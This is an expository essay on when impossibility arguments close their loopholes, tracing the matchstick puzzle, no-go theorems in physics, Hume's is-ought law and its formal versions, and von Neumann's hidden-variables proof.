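# When impossibility arguments have closed their loopholes, and how to tell

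## What an impossibility argument consists of and where it can fail

An impossibility argument is an argument that nobody can reach a stated goal by any means of a given kind. Mathematics, physics, economics and philosophy all have famous examples. Most rest on an impossibility theorem, a proof that certain conditions cannot all hold together. Physicists call such a result a no-go theorem. The entry *no-go theorem* in nLab, an online reference work, defines it as a theorem showing that some approach is impossible even though it looks as if it should work. In debates about AI, people use such arguments to conclude that some hope for advanced systems cannot be fulfilled. The strength of that conclusion depends on the theorem's conditions and on whether the real problem meets them.

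### Six matches on a table

Six matches cannot be laid out on a table to form four triangles with sides exactly one match long. Four triangles have twelve sides between them. On a flat surface, a match can be a side of at most two triangles, one to its left and one to its right, so six matches supply twelve sides only if every match is a side of two triangles. But any figure on a table has an outer edge, and a match on that edge is a side of only one triangle because there is bare table on its other side.

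Three of the matches can also form a triangle on the table while the other three lean inward from its corners until their tips meet. This makes a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces and six edges. Every edge borders two faces, so the six matches supply exactly twelve triangle sides, and there is no outer edge. The proof contained no mistake, but it assumed that the figure lies flat, which the usual wording of the puzzle does not require. Macmillan's *The matchstick problem*, a textbook figure adapted from a 1963 article by M. Scheerer, calls only for four equilateral triangles from six matches.

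Flatness is a hidden premise here, an assumption that the conclusion needs but the argument does not state. It came in with the representation, the mathematical objects chosen to stand for the real thing. Here line segments in a plane stand for matches; in later cases rankings stand for preferences and formal proofs stand for trust. The theorem is that no such figure exists in the plane. The practical conclusion is that nobody can make four triangles out of six matches. The bridge claim is the unproved step from the theorem to the practical conclusion. A loophole is any premise, choice of representation or bridge claim that a critic could deny while keeping the goal. An escape is a worked-out way through a loophole, together with its drawbacks, such as the glue needed to hold a tetrahedron together.

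A list of loopholes can easily be too short. On a physics discussion site, Treadstone 71's thread *Solving the "Impossible" Matchstick Triangles* quoted a puzzle from a book by Mario Livio, which asks for exactly four equilateral triangles made from six matches. Livio gives the tetrahedron as the answer and adds that no solution exists in two dimensions, but readers of the thread found one. They made a large triangle from three matches, then laid each of the other three from the midpoint of one side, parallel to a neighbouring side. This divides the large triangle into four small ones with sides half a match long, and the spare halves stick out. Livio's claim about flat solutions therefore had a hidden premise, that a side is a whole match. The large outline is arguably a fifth triangle, however, and one participant replied that whole-match sides are part of the classic problem, which Livio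 had merely worded sloppily. Another remembered a classmate who built the numeral 4 from three matches and put a single triangle after it, which fits the puzzle's wording but doesn't make four triangles.

An argument is closed when every known way of denying it either fails or gives up the goal, and there is positive reason to think the list of denials is exhaustive, meaning that it leaves none out. The argument that six matches cannot make four equal triangles on a flat table, with each side a whole match, is closed because its proof has so few steps that a reader can check what each one uses. The broader claim, that six matches cannot make four equal triangles at all, failed and is now narrowed, meaning that it holds only for a smaller goal or a smaller class of cases than its proponents first claimed.

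### The parts of a no-go theorem

Arguments about the world have more parts than a puzzle does, and some are harder to see. Dardashti (2021) worked through an episode from particle physics in *No-Go Theorems* to identify these parts.

In physics, a symmetry is a change that leaves the laws the same. External symmetries act on space and time, such as moving a whole experiment a metre to the left. Internal symmetries act on the kind of particle. For example, protons and neutrons are interchangeable as far as the strong nuclear force is concerned. In the 1960s, physicists wanted to combine the two kinds of symmetry in one structure where each would affect the other. They hoped this would explain why the proton and neutron differ slightly in mass, and would group particles of different spin into a single family. Combining the symmetries without either affecting the other was always possible,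 but it achieved neither aim.

McGlinn proved in 1964 that, under certain mathematical assumptions, spacetime and internal symmetries can only be combined side by side. O'Raifeartaigh relaxed those assumptions a year later. In 1967 Coleman and Mandula derived the same conclusion from five stated conditions within a physical theory of how particles scatter, and most work on the question stopped.

Between 1971 and 1974, three groups produced the forbidden combination while working on other problems, and none of their first papers mentioned Coleman and Mandula. They could do so because the theorem depended on an assumption missing from the list of five conditions. Coleman and Mandula had represented symmetries by Lie algebras, in which two elements *a* and *b* combine through the difference *ab* − *ba*. The three groups used graded Lie algebras, which mathematicians had described in the mid-1950s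 and in which some elements combine through the sum *ab* + *ba*. Dardashti writes that they did this without explicitly realising it. Physicists now call the result supersymmetry.

Dardashti distinguishes five elements in a no-go theorem:

- The goal, G, is what someone hopes to achieve, such as a real union of the two symmetries, or four triangles.
- The physical premises, P, are the claims about the world that go into the derivation. One is that space and time have the symmetries of special relativity. For the puzzle, one is that the matches are straight and equally long.
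- The mathematical structure, M, is what represents those premises, together with the tools of the proof: Lie algebras in the physics, line segments in a plane on the table.
- The framework, F, is the setting of the proof, which may be pure mathematics, an established theory or a model. McGlinn worked in the first of these settings, Coleman and Mandula in the second.
- The background assumptions, B, play no part in the derivation, but a solution must respect them. O'Raifeartaigh found that mathematics does permit some real combinations, and rejected them because they would wreck something else in physics. In one, physicists could not always define an operation that quantum mechanics needs to keep measured quantities real numbers. Similarly, anyone who snaps six matches in half can make four small triangles at once, and breaks a rule that nobody thought to state.

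On this definition, a no-go result exists when a consequence of P, represented by M within F, contradicts either G or B. Dardashti acknowledges that the boundaries between these elements are vague and that the elements depend on one another. He separates them because in practice a researcher can usually change one while keeping most of the others fixed.

The theorem establishes only that the five elements contradict one another, so at least one of not-G, not-P, not-M, not-F and not-B must hold. Researchers need evidence from outside the theorem to choose among these, and some elements have stronger support than others. Conservation of energy has enormous support, but Coleman and Mandula also needed a smoothness condition on scattering, which they introduced for the derivation and defended by remarking that most physicists believed it. Two people who rank such premises differently will draw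 different conclusions from the same theorem without making a logical mistake. In practice, researchers tend to drop the goal because it is the one element that nobody has yet established. They did so with Coleman and Mandula's theorem, and for some thirty years with John von Neumann's 1932 proof about hidden variables in quantum mechanics.

Dardashti draws five lessons about no-go theorems. First, their structure is more complex than people usually say. Second, a no-go theorem does not settle which of its elements to give up. Third, we therefore cannot draw a single conclusion from it. Fourth, the mathematical structure deserves more attention than it gets. Fifth, no-go theorems are "(at first) best understood as go theorems", meaning as guides to what to try next.

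The lesson about mathematical structure matters most when deciding whether an argument is closed. Experiments can support a physical premise directly, but they can only show that a mathematical structure is too poor to describe some observation. That result doesn't rule out any richer structure, and nobody has a list of all mathematical structures to check. A list of escapes that looks exhaustive may therefore cover only the structures people have thought of using so far.

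If researchers replace the mathematical structure and meet a new no-go theorem or physically unacceptable consequences, the original structure gains support, and so does the reading that the goal really is impossible. Repeated failures of this kind can bring an argument closer to closed, though this takes far longer than proving the theorem did. An argument can close faster when the goal is itself mathematical, as with unit triangles in a plane, because the structure is then part of the goal, so replacing it sets a different goal. This is probably why, as Dardashti notes, mathematicians seldom disagree about what their impossibility results imply, while physicists argue over theirs for decades.

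### Three kinds of failure

The derivation may contain an error. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model and withdrew three of them the next day. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. Such errors can often be repaired, as happened with Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem on combining preferences. *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (Holliday, Norman and Pacuit, 2021) recounts that a counterexample disproved his original statement for more than three candidates, and that computers have since checked proofs of the theorem.

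A valid derivation may still start from a premise that is false or one that is optional. Evidence counts against a false premise. An optional premise may be reasonable in other settings, but the goal never required it. Flatness and ordinary Lie algebras were both optional premises. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch, 2023) compares the assumptions of a no-go theorem to the dials of a combination lock. The theorem shows that the goal can't be reached under one combination of assumptions, and someone who still wants to reach it can change one of them.

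The bridge claim may also fail, even when every premise is acceptable, because the goal in the theorem differs from what people want. Dardashti points out that proving a demanding goal impossible does not prove a weaker goal impossible, even if achieving the first would also achieve the second. For example, proving that four triangles cannot be made flat does not rule out making them in three dimensions.

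Freeborn and colleagues describe a practical case from the mid-1990s, when the United States Forest Service had to plan land use in the Shoshone National Forest around a proposed oil and gas lease. The law by then expected the Service to involve the oil company, local industries and other parts of government. The Service went ahead with participatory planning, even though Arrow's theorem, on a naive reading, meant that no fair procedure could combine the parties' rankings of the plans. Freeborn and colleagues argue that the Service needed a decision the parties would see as fair and transparent and so would not challenge, and that this did not require a procedure satisfying all of Arrow's conditions.

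A valid proof protects against only one of these failures, an error in the derivation, because it guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises as written. The strictest tests of validity now come from proof checkers such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its own formal language. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Even after the most rigorous check it describes, the user still has to trust that the formal statement contains no errors.

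Such errors are easy to make. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives two lines of code that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and any *n* of at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false, because the two sides are equal when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero. A formal result can also be correct but differ from the one a reader has in mind. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. In one case the paper announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, while the code proves a corollary from partway through the paper.

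Formal checking gives some help with premises. Holliday and colleagues value it because it lets them track exactly which assumptions each result needs. If someone had formalized Coleman and Mandula's theorem in Lean, the code would have had to include the words "Lie algebra", but nothing in it would have marked that assumption as optional.

### The choice of cases

The history that follows covers seven arguments. Five of them figure in debates about AI: the gap between "is" and "ought", the claim that rational agents must maximise expected utility, Arrow's theorem, the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for agents reasoning about their successors, and the no-free-lunch theorems about learning and search. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists Arrow's theorem, Löb's theorem and the no-free-lunch theorems in its table of results "of interest to AI researchers". It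 also found that some of the theorems it covered were too specific, or had implicit assumptions that limited their use. The other two, about hidden variables in quantum mechanics and about problems that no machine can solve, serve as comparisons because they show what a closed or nearly closed case looks like.

These seven arguments cannot show how often impossibility arguments fail in general. All are famous, partly because people spent decades attacking them. Arguments that failed within a week, or that nobody doubted, left little or no literature on their loopholes. Dardashti's further examples of no-go theorems that physicists got round have the same limitation. One is a proof that certain particles cannot be simulated on a lattice, which physicists circumvented by adding a dimension, much as with the matches. He suggests that such a record might by itself support his view of no-go theorems,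 but he chose the examples because physicists had got round them, and he doesn't count the theorems that held.

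## From 1739: no "ought" from an "is"

Hume's Law is the rule that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", meaning that purely factual premises cannot prove a conclusion about what someone ought to do. It is named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who began publishing *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739. Logicians have since refuted the rule in its simplest form and proved several narrower versions.

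### Hume's paragraph

The rule comes from the last paragraph of *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of the *Treatise* in which Hume argues that people do not discover right and wrong by reasoning. He holds that reason can only compare ideas or infer matters of fact, and he looks for vice in both. He allows four relations between ideas that can be proved: resemblance, contrariety, degrees of a quality, and proportions of quantity or number. All four also hold between lifeless things. A sapling that outgrows and kills its parent oak stands in the same relations to it as a child who murders a parent, but nobody blames the sapling. For matters of fact, Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every angle. The reader will find passions, motives and thoughts, but no vice until he looks at his own feeling of disapproval.

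Hume saw that a critic might call his list of four relations incomplete. He answered that he did not know what to reply until the critic pointed out the new relation, because nobody can refute an unexplained system. But he required any new relation to hold only between a mind's actions and external objects, and he required its defender to prove that it would move every well-disposed mind.

Hume then observes that other writers begin with the existence of God or with human affairs, connecting their words with "is" and "is not", and then suddenly use "ought" in every sentence. He asks them to explain "what seems altogether inconceivable, how this new relation can be a deduction from others".

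Readers have taken two different claims from this. The first is that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a moral conclusion. The second is that moral facts are not natural facts, such as facts about pain, desire or custom. The first could be true even if the second were false, just as no rule of logic leads from "the glass holds water" to "the glass holds H₂O", although water is H₂O.

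In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Charles Pigden separates the logical claim from a claim about meaning. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is not valid by its form alone, because "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form. It becomes valid with the extra premise "No bachelor has a wife", which is true by definition. Pigden calls such a premise an analytic bridge principle. He uses "logical autonomy" for the claim that moral conclusions never follow from non-moral premises by logic alone, and "semantic autonomy" for the stronger claim that they don't follow even when analytic bridge principles are added.

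Pigden argues that Hume held only the logical claim. Hume's logic professor at Edinburgh, Colin Drummond, taught that the conclusion of a valid argument contains no matter that is missing from the premises. If that is right, "ought" cannot appear for the first time in a conclusion, and the same is true of non-moral words such as "hedgehog". Hume also relied on bridge principles. He defined virtue as whatever gives a spectator a pleasing sentiment of approval, and he used such definitions to argue from facts about human feelings to a duty to keep promises.

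### Prior's dilemma

In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior published counterexamples that use nothing except elementary logic. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book with the same title, presents the central ones as a dilemma. Let F be the factual sentence "Tea-drinking is common in England", and let N be the moral sentence "All New Zealanders ought to be shot". Two arguments are then valid:

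- F. Therefore, F or N.
- F or N. Not F. Therefore, N.

The argument from F is valid because an "or" sentence is true whenever at least one side is true. The argument to N is valid because, when one side of a true "or" sentence is false, the other must be true. If "F or N" is a moral sentence, the argument from F is a counterexample to Hume's Law, because it has a factual premise and a moral conclusion. If "F or N" is factual, the argument to N is a counterexample, because it has two factual premises and a moral conclusion.

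*A Farewell to Fragility*, Lloyd Humberstone's 2024 review of the same book, lists the few assumptions the dilemma needs. Both forms of inference must be valid. At least one factual sentence must have a factual negation. And every sentence, including mixed cases, must be classed as either moral or non-moral.

Rejecting the form of inference in the argument to N, as some logicians do, does not save the law. Humberstone gives a variant that avoids this inference by assuming that the negation of a non-moral sentence is always non-moral. "F or N" follows from F, so it must be non-moral, and so must its negation, "neither F nor N". That negation entails "not N", so "not N" and its negation are non-moral too. But the negation of "not N" entails N, so a moral sentence again follows from a non-moral one.

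People who repeated Hume's Law therefore tacitly assumed that they could sort sentences one at a time into factual and moral, so that no valid argument had only factual premises and a moral conclusion. Prior's dilemma rules out any such sorting.

Even so, the tea arguments look like a trick. Humberstone cites a reply by Shorter, who called such inferences useless because nobody could use both to establish anything. An argument is sound when it is valid and its premises are true. These two cannot both be sound, because the argument from F assumes that tea-drinking is common in England and the argument to N assumes that it is not.

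### Narrower laws with proofs

Toomas Karmo turned this observation into a theorem in 1988. As Humberstone reports his definition, a sentence is ethical in a possible world if changing the ethical standard would change its truth-value there, and non-ethical otherwise. "F or N" is therefore non-ethical where tea-drinking is common, because it is true whatever the standard, but ethical where tea-drinking is not common, because its truth then depends on N.

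It follows that no sound argument leads from non-ethical premises to an ethical conclusion. If the premises are true and non-ethical in some world, they are true there under every standard. The conclusion of a valid argument from them is then also true there under every standard, so it is non-ethical too. The theorem also covers a harder case, in which "Everything Alfie says is true" and "Alfie says that everyone ought to be sincere" both look factual but together entail that everyone ought to be sincere. In any world where both are true, a standard that did not require sincerity would make the first sentence false, so that sentence is ethical there. A drawback is that a sentence's class now depends on the facts. A disjunction about tea and New Zealanders would change from non-ethical to ethical if the English gave up tea.

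Pigden's own repair, from 1989, restricts what may follow from what instead of reclassifying sentences. He proved that if a non-logical term appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, replacing it with any other term of the same grammatical type leaves the argument valid. From F we can infer "F or all New Zealanders ought to be shot", but we can equally infer "F or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs", so the moral term in the first conclusion is vacuous. Pigden's law is that nobody can derive a non-vacuous "ought" from an "is". The same restriction applies to "hedgehogs", which is why he considers the law neutral about the nature of morality. The law also requires "ought" to be a non-logical term, so Pigden has to deny that deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, is really logic.

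Gerhard Schurz accepted deontic logic, in which an operator O stands for "it ought to be that". In 1997 he proved that if O appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, replacing any predicate inside the scope of O with any other of the same type leaves the argument valid. So if factual premises yield a conclusion containing "we ought to smite the godless", they also yield that conclusion with "godly" in place of "godless". Schurz calls such conclusions ought-irrelevant, because they do not favour one action over another.

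Schurz's theorem holds only for logics whose axioms include no bridge principles. For Schurz, a bridge principle is one in which the same schematic letter occurs both inside and outside the scope of O. An example is "If it ought to be that A, then A is possible", which many philosophers accept as "ought implies can". Its contrapositive lets us infer from "Smith cannot pay" that it is not the case that Smith ought to pay. Mavrodes used the principle against Hume's Law in 1964. Peter Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, argued similarly that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory".

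A defender of Hume's law could answer Mavrodes that a denial of obligation is not a moral claim. Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, finds this unpersuasive, because the same reasoning supports "whatever is necessary is permissible", which contains no negation. She concludes that the law needs a limit.

### Russell's theorem and its critics

Russell began from the fact that other rules of the same kind also have counterexamples like Prior's. She and Greg Restall compared several of these rules in *Barriers to Consequence* (2010). One is that particular premises never entail a universal conclusion, and another is that premises about the past never entail a conclusion about the future. Few people doubt either rule, despite the counterexamples.

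The method is to ask which changes could make a sentence false. Pigden's review illustrates it with the Cambridge spies. "Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia" stays true however many spies we add to the story. "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" is true in a story with only those two, but becomes false when we add Blunt and Cairncross, who stayed in Britain. For Hume's Law, the relevant change is a change of norms. A model here contains a set of possible worlds. One is actual, and some are "superb", meaning that everything in them is as it ought to be. "It ought to be that p" is true when p holds in every superb world. We change the norms by choosing a different set of superb worlds and leaving everything else unchanged.

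In 2010 Restall and Russell counted a sentence as descriptive if, whenever it is true, it stays true under every change of norms, and as normative if, whenever it is true, some change of norms makes it false. They proved that descriptive premises that can all be true together never entail a normative conclusion. On these definitions "F or N" is neither descriptive nor normative, so the theorem does not apply to it. Vranas objected that this leaves out too much, because "F or N" is equivalent to "if not F, then N", the moral premise someone would need to get from "not F" to N. Schurz objected that the theorem did not cover logics containing both necessity and obligation, so it did not answer Mavrodes.

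Russell's later definition meets both objections, and she developed it at length in a 2023 book, *Barriers to Entailment*. A sentence is now normative if there is at least one model in which it is true and a change of norms makes it false. Everything else is descriptive, so there is no third class. The same test applies to a set of premises taken together. Her theorem is:

> A descriptive set of premises does not entail a normative conclusion unless the conclusion stays true under every change of norms in every model of the premises.

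To prove this, suppose the exception does not apply. Then the premises are true in some model, and some change to that model's norms makes the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they are still true after the change. The changed model has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

Prior's argument from F now falls under the exception, because changing the norms doesn't affect tea-drinking and F alone makes "F or N" true. His argument to N fails as a counterexample because its premises are normative. Mavrodes's argument also falls under the exception, because if Smith pays in no possible world, no choice of superb worlds can make paying obligatory.

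Anyone can rescue a rule by listing its counterexamples as exceptions, so the exception needs a justification. Russell finds one in a case outside ethics. David Lewis imagined two gods who know every truth that can be put without words like "I" and "here". One is angry and the other generous, and neither seems able to deduce which of them he is. But if all gods live on mountains, each can deduce "If I am a god, I live on a mountain". Almost everyone would accept both the barrier and the exception here, because the premise makes this conclusion true whoever is speaking.

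Humberstone's 2024 review is admiring but raises two difficulties. He objects that Hume's Law was about the status of each premise, whereas Russell classifies the premises as a group. In his view, this concedes Prior's point and addresses a different question. The objection has limited force against the final theorem, which still covers the original case because premises that are each descriptive are also descriptive as a group.

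His difficulty with the exception is more serious. The same general theorem yields a barrier against deriving "something is F" from "everything is F". That inference is valid, since logicians usually assume that at least one thing exists, and the theorem remains true only because the inference falls under the "unless" clause. The theorem's form therefore does not distinguish sensible barriers from silly ones.

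Russell considered the complaint that "unless" amounts to "unless it does". She replied that her clause is stronger, since it requires the conclusion to be true after every change of norms, not just in the original model. The clause is stronger by itself, but the two conditions coincide when the premises are descriptive. Every changed model is then another model of the premises, so a conclusion that follows from them must be true there too. The theorem is therefore less about whether factual premises entail moral conclusions than about which ones they can entail. Given the facts in the premises, such a conclusion must hold under every choice of norms, so facts alone cannot decide between two sets of norms that are both compatible with them.

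Prior refuted Hume's Law as people had usually stated it, and nobody has restored that version. Several narrower versions are now theorems. Their restrictions came from the counterexamples. Karmo built on the point that Prior's two arguments cannot both be sound, Pigden and Schurz on the irrelevance of the added moral words, and Russell on cases where the facts ensure that the norms make no difference. Each version rules out roughly what Hume seems to have had in mind, which was deriving a substantive moral demand from facts by logic alone.

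### Searle's promise

The theorems do not exclude a derivation that relies on the meanings of words. John Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, offered the most famous one:

1. Jones said, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones made Smith a promise of five dollars.
3. Jones took on an obligation to hand over the money.
4. Jones now has that obligation.
5. Jones ought to pay.

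Searle adds premises to connect the lines and maintains that none is evaluative. Between 1 and 2 he adds a fact about English, that anyone who says these words under certain conditions makes a promise, and the fact that those conditions hold. For example, Jones is conscious, speaks English, and is not acting in a play. Between 2 and 3 he adds that anyone who makes a promise places himself under an obligation, which he regards as true by definition. The steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5 each need a similar definition and the premise that other things are equal, because something may release Jones from his obligation or outweigh it.

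Thomson and Thomson replied in 1964 that "other things are equal" is itself a moral premise, since it means that no stronger duty conflicts with paying. Searle had anticipated this objection and held that the condition is met if nobody can in fact give a reason against paying, which need not involve any evaluation. His fallback was to move the clause into the conclusion, which becomes "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay." Pigden thinks the fallback works against the Thomsons, because a conditional duty is still a moral claim.

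R. M. Hare's objection to the supposed definition linking promises to duties, also from 1964, is harder to answer. In Pigden's restatement, a sentence is not true by definition if someone can deny it and still understand all its words. William Godwin knew what a promise was, yet in 1793 he argued, perhaps wrongly, that a promise adds nothing to our duties and that we ought to do what we have promised only if it was already right.

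Pigden adds a parallel from duelling. The Duke of Wellington, while prime minister, challenged Lord Winchelsea to a duel for publicly accusing him of plotting against English liberties. By the rules of duelling, Winchelsea ought to have fought or apologised. If Searle's method works for promises, it also seems to show that Winchelsea had a moral duty to fight unless he apologised. Most people would say he had a duty only according to the rules of duelling. By the same reasoning, line 5 should read "According to the rules of promising, Jones ought to pay". To remove that qualification, we need the evaluative premise that people morally ought to follow the rules of promising.

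Searle first answered, in the 1964 paper, that whether we should have the institution of promising is a different question from whether, within it, one ought to keep promises. He thought the second question was as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. Later he added that obligations require some form of acceptance, so a challenge could not bind Winchelsea the way a promise binds Jones. Pigden replies that people have often recognised duties they never accepted, such as duties to parents or to a hereditary ruler.

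The dispute is over whether someone who describes an institution from outside can reach an unqualified "ought" without endorsing the institution. The duelling case suggests that they cannot. Critics disagree about where the evaluative premise enters. Sikora (1975) agreed with Searle that a promise logically implies at least a provisional obligation, but denied that purely factual evidence could settle whether someone had promised.

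### What the theorems leave open

Neither Searle's failure nor Russell's theorem shows that every bridge principle fails. Suppose a philosopher thinks it true by definition that whatever causes needless pain ought not to happen. She can build this into her logic by discarding every model that violates it. "This causes needless pain" then entails "This ought not to happen", and Russell's theorem still holds, because the inference now falls under the exception. Russell notes that her barrier still holds under such changes of logic, and that the main danger is an implausible classification of sentences. Her theorem therefore can't be used to decide whether the philosopher's definition is correct. Neither can Schurz's, which assumes that the logic contains no bridge principles.

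Each bridge principle needs its own argument. Pigden rejects Hume's own definition of virtue because an informed and impartial spectator could conceivably approve of something that is not a virtue. A principle may also be true without being true by definition. Someone who believes that people ought to do whatever produces the most happiness can validly derive duties from this belief and facts about happiness, but the belief is itself a moral premise. Researchers also need added assumptions to infer people's values from their behaviour, a problem that belongs with the no-free-lunch theorems.

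The theorems also leave open whether moral facts are natural facts. Many philosophers believe that two situations cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way, so that the non-moral facts fix the moral ones. Pigden points out that this is compatible with Hume's Law, because a connection can be necessary without being a truth of logic. He adds that nobody takes the barrier between past and future to show that claims about the future are neither true nor false. The barrier between "is" and "ought" has the same kind of proof, so it gives no reason to think that moral claims are neither true nor false.

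Finally, all of these results concern deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Records of past weather don't entail anything about tomorrow's, but forecasters use them as evidence. Facts about suffering might similarly support a moral conclusion without entailing it. Whether they do depends on what counts as evidence for a moral claim, which a theorem about entailment cannot settle.

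## From 1932: hidden variables in quantum mechanics

Physicists can test some of the premises in their impossibility arguments, whereas no experiment can test Hume's Law. The arguments against hidden variables are a famous example. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results, and a hidden-variable theory would add facts that fix each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that many physicists wrongly took to rule out all such theories, and a working one appeared in 1952. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved a narrower result about theories in which no influence travels faster than light, and experiments have since closed almost every loophole in it.

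### What von Neumann set out to prove

Physicists had a precedent for hidden variables. They can describe a gas statistically, by its temperature and pressure, while each molecule has a definite position and speed that nobody tracks. Perhaps the probabilities of quantum mechanics also come from ignorance of finer detail.

Spin is a magnetic property of particles. An experimenter can measure it along any direction with a suitably placed magnet, and in convenient units the result is always +1 or −1. If a particle is prepared so that its spin along a direction *x* is certain to be +1, measuring its spin along the perpendicular direction *y* gives +1 half the time and −1 half the time. Quantum mechanics gives no way to predict which. In a hidden-variable theory, two such particles that gave different results would have differed before the measurement.

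Quantum mechanics represents each measurable quantity by an operator, which for spin is a two-by-two matrix. The possible results are numbers computed from the operator, called its eigenvalues. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, set out the four assumptions from which von Neumann argued:

- Every quantity has an average over any large collection of systems.
- Averages add. The average of *R* + *S* is the average of *R* plus the average of *S*, even when nobody can measure *R* and *S* together.
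- Each quantity corresponds to exactly one operator, and a function of the quantity, such as its square, corresponds to the same function of the operator.
- The sum of two quantities corresponds to the sum of their operators.

Von Neumann proved that under these assumptions no collection of systems gives the same result every time for every quantity. A hidden-variable theory needs such collections, because systems with the same quantum state and hidden variables should behave alike. He concluded that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for any non-statistical description of these processes to be possible.

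### Why the values cannot add

The trouble lies in the assumption that averages add, and two spin components are enough to show it. Call their operators σₓ and σᵧ. Each has the square 1, and σₓσᵧ + σᵧσₓ = 0, so

(σₓ + σᵧ)² = σₓ² + σᵧ² + σₓσᵧ + σᵧσₓ = 2.

A measurement of the sum therefore gives +√2 or −√2, about ±1.41. To measure the sum, an experimenter turns the magnet halfway between *x* and *y* and multiplies the result by √2.

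Suppose that hidden variables fix the result of every measurement on a particle. The average of a measurement over particles exactly like it is then that one result, so if averages add, individual results must add too. But two results that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2, never √2 or −√2. The hidden variables therefore cannot exist if von Neumann's assumptions hold.

Averages do add in quantum mechanics. For the particle whose spin along *x* is certain to be +1, the averages along *x* and *y* are 1 and 0. The halfway measurement gives +√2 about 85% of the time and −√2 about 15% of the time, which averages to 1. But these averages are taken over many particles measured in three different ways, and they don't require the three results to add for any one particle.

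Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, proved the point with a small working model whose hidden variable is a number λ, spread evenly between −½ and ½. For the particle above, the model always gives +1 along *x*. Along *y* it gives +1 when λ is positive and −1 when λ is negative. The halfway measurement gives +√2 when λ is above about −0.35 and −√2 otherwise. At λ = 0.2 the results are 1, 1 and √2, so the third is not the sum of the first two. But the averages over all values of λ are 1, 0 and 1, as quantum mechanics predicts.

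### Hermann, Bohm and Bell

Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, had raised the same objection in 1935. She wrote that von Neumann's proof "stands or falls" with the additivity of averages. She noted that additivity needs a proof of its own for quantities that nobody can measure together. It follows from quantum mechanics for a collection of systems that share a quantum state, but not for a smaller group selected by some further feature, such as the value of a hidden variable.

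Few physicists noticed Hermann's criticism of von Neumann's proof. *Grete Hermann* (2008) calls this "something of an embarrassment for institutionalized science". Dennis Dieks gives more ordinary reasons in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018). Hermann published her essay in a little-known philosophical series, and the four-page summary she wrote for a science journal left von Neumann out. She also argued that nobody needed hidden variables, because physicists can identify the causes of a quantum event after it has happened. Leading physicists had, however, read her earlier manuscript of 1933. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker replied on Niels Bohr's behalf and conceded that mathematics alone could not exclude a deterministic extension of quantum mechanics.

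In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm published such an extension, completing an idea Louis de Broglie had proposed in 1927. In Bohm's theory particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides their motion. Measuring anything else need not reveal a value the particle already had. For instance, a particle shut in a box may be at rest, yet a measurement will find it moving, as quantum mechanics predicts, because the measurement changes the wave, which then moves the particle. There is no reason to expect such results to add. According to Dieks, Bohm heard that von Neumann accepted the theory as consistent.

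Physicists were still citing von Neumann's proof as decisive in 1963. Bell's critique of it did not appear until 1966, two years after his better-known theorem. APS's *John Stewart Bell Quietly Rings in New Era of Quantum Theory* attributes the delay to a misfiled manuscript and unreturned mail.

Bell also examined a stronger proof, based on work by the mathematician Andrew Gleason. It requires averages to add only for quantities that an experimenter can measure together, yet it still excludes hidden variables for all but the simplest quantum systems. Bell found that it also relies on an unstated premise, that measuring a quantity gives the same result whatever else is measured alongside it. Different combinations of measurements need different apparatus, and the apparatus may affect the result. "The danger in fact was not in the explicit but in the implicit assumptions", he wrote. Von Neumann,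 by contrast, had stated and labelled the premise that made his proof fail.

### The defence of von Neumann

Bell later called von Neumann's proof "foolish". Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, argues that Bell misread it. Von Neumann knew that the results of individual measurements need not add up. His example was the energy of an electron in an atom, which is the sum of a term that depends on momentum and one that depends on position. Physicists find this energy from the frequencies of light that the atom emits, not by measuring the two terms and adding them.

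Bub therefore reads the additivity of averages as a definition of what "*R* + *S*" means when nobody can measure *R* and *S* together. A definition cannot be false, so a hidden-variable theory has to give up the match between quantities and operators instead. On this reading, the proof excludes theories in which the operators of quantum mechanics represent properties that particles have before anyone measures them. Bohm's theory is not of this kind. Dieks agrees, and points to passages where von Neumann claims only that hidden variables would require essential changes to quantum mechanics.

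Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann's fourth assumption already defines the sum as whatever quantity corresponds to the sum of the operators. The additivity of averages is then a further claim, which could be false. Von Neumann never considered dropping it for groups of systems with the same hidden variables, although doing so changes none of the predictions of quantum mechanics. *Indeterminism and Undecidability* (2020) takes a middle position, arguing that the result was correct and not circular but that von Neumann read too much into it. *Hidden Variables* (2024) continues the dispute and aims to rehabilitate his analysis.

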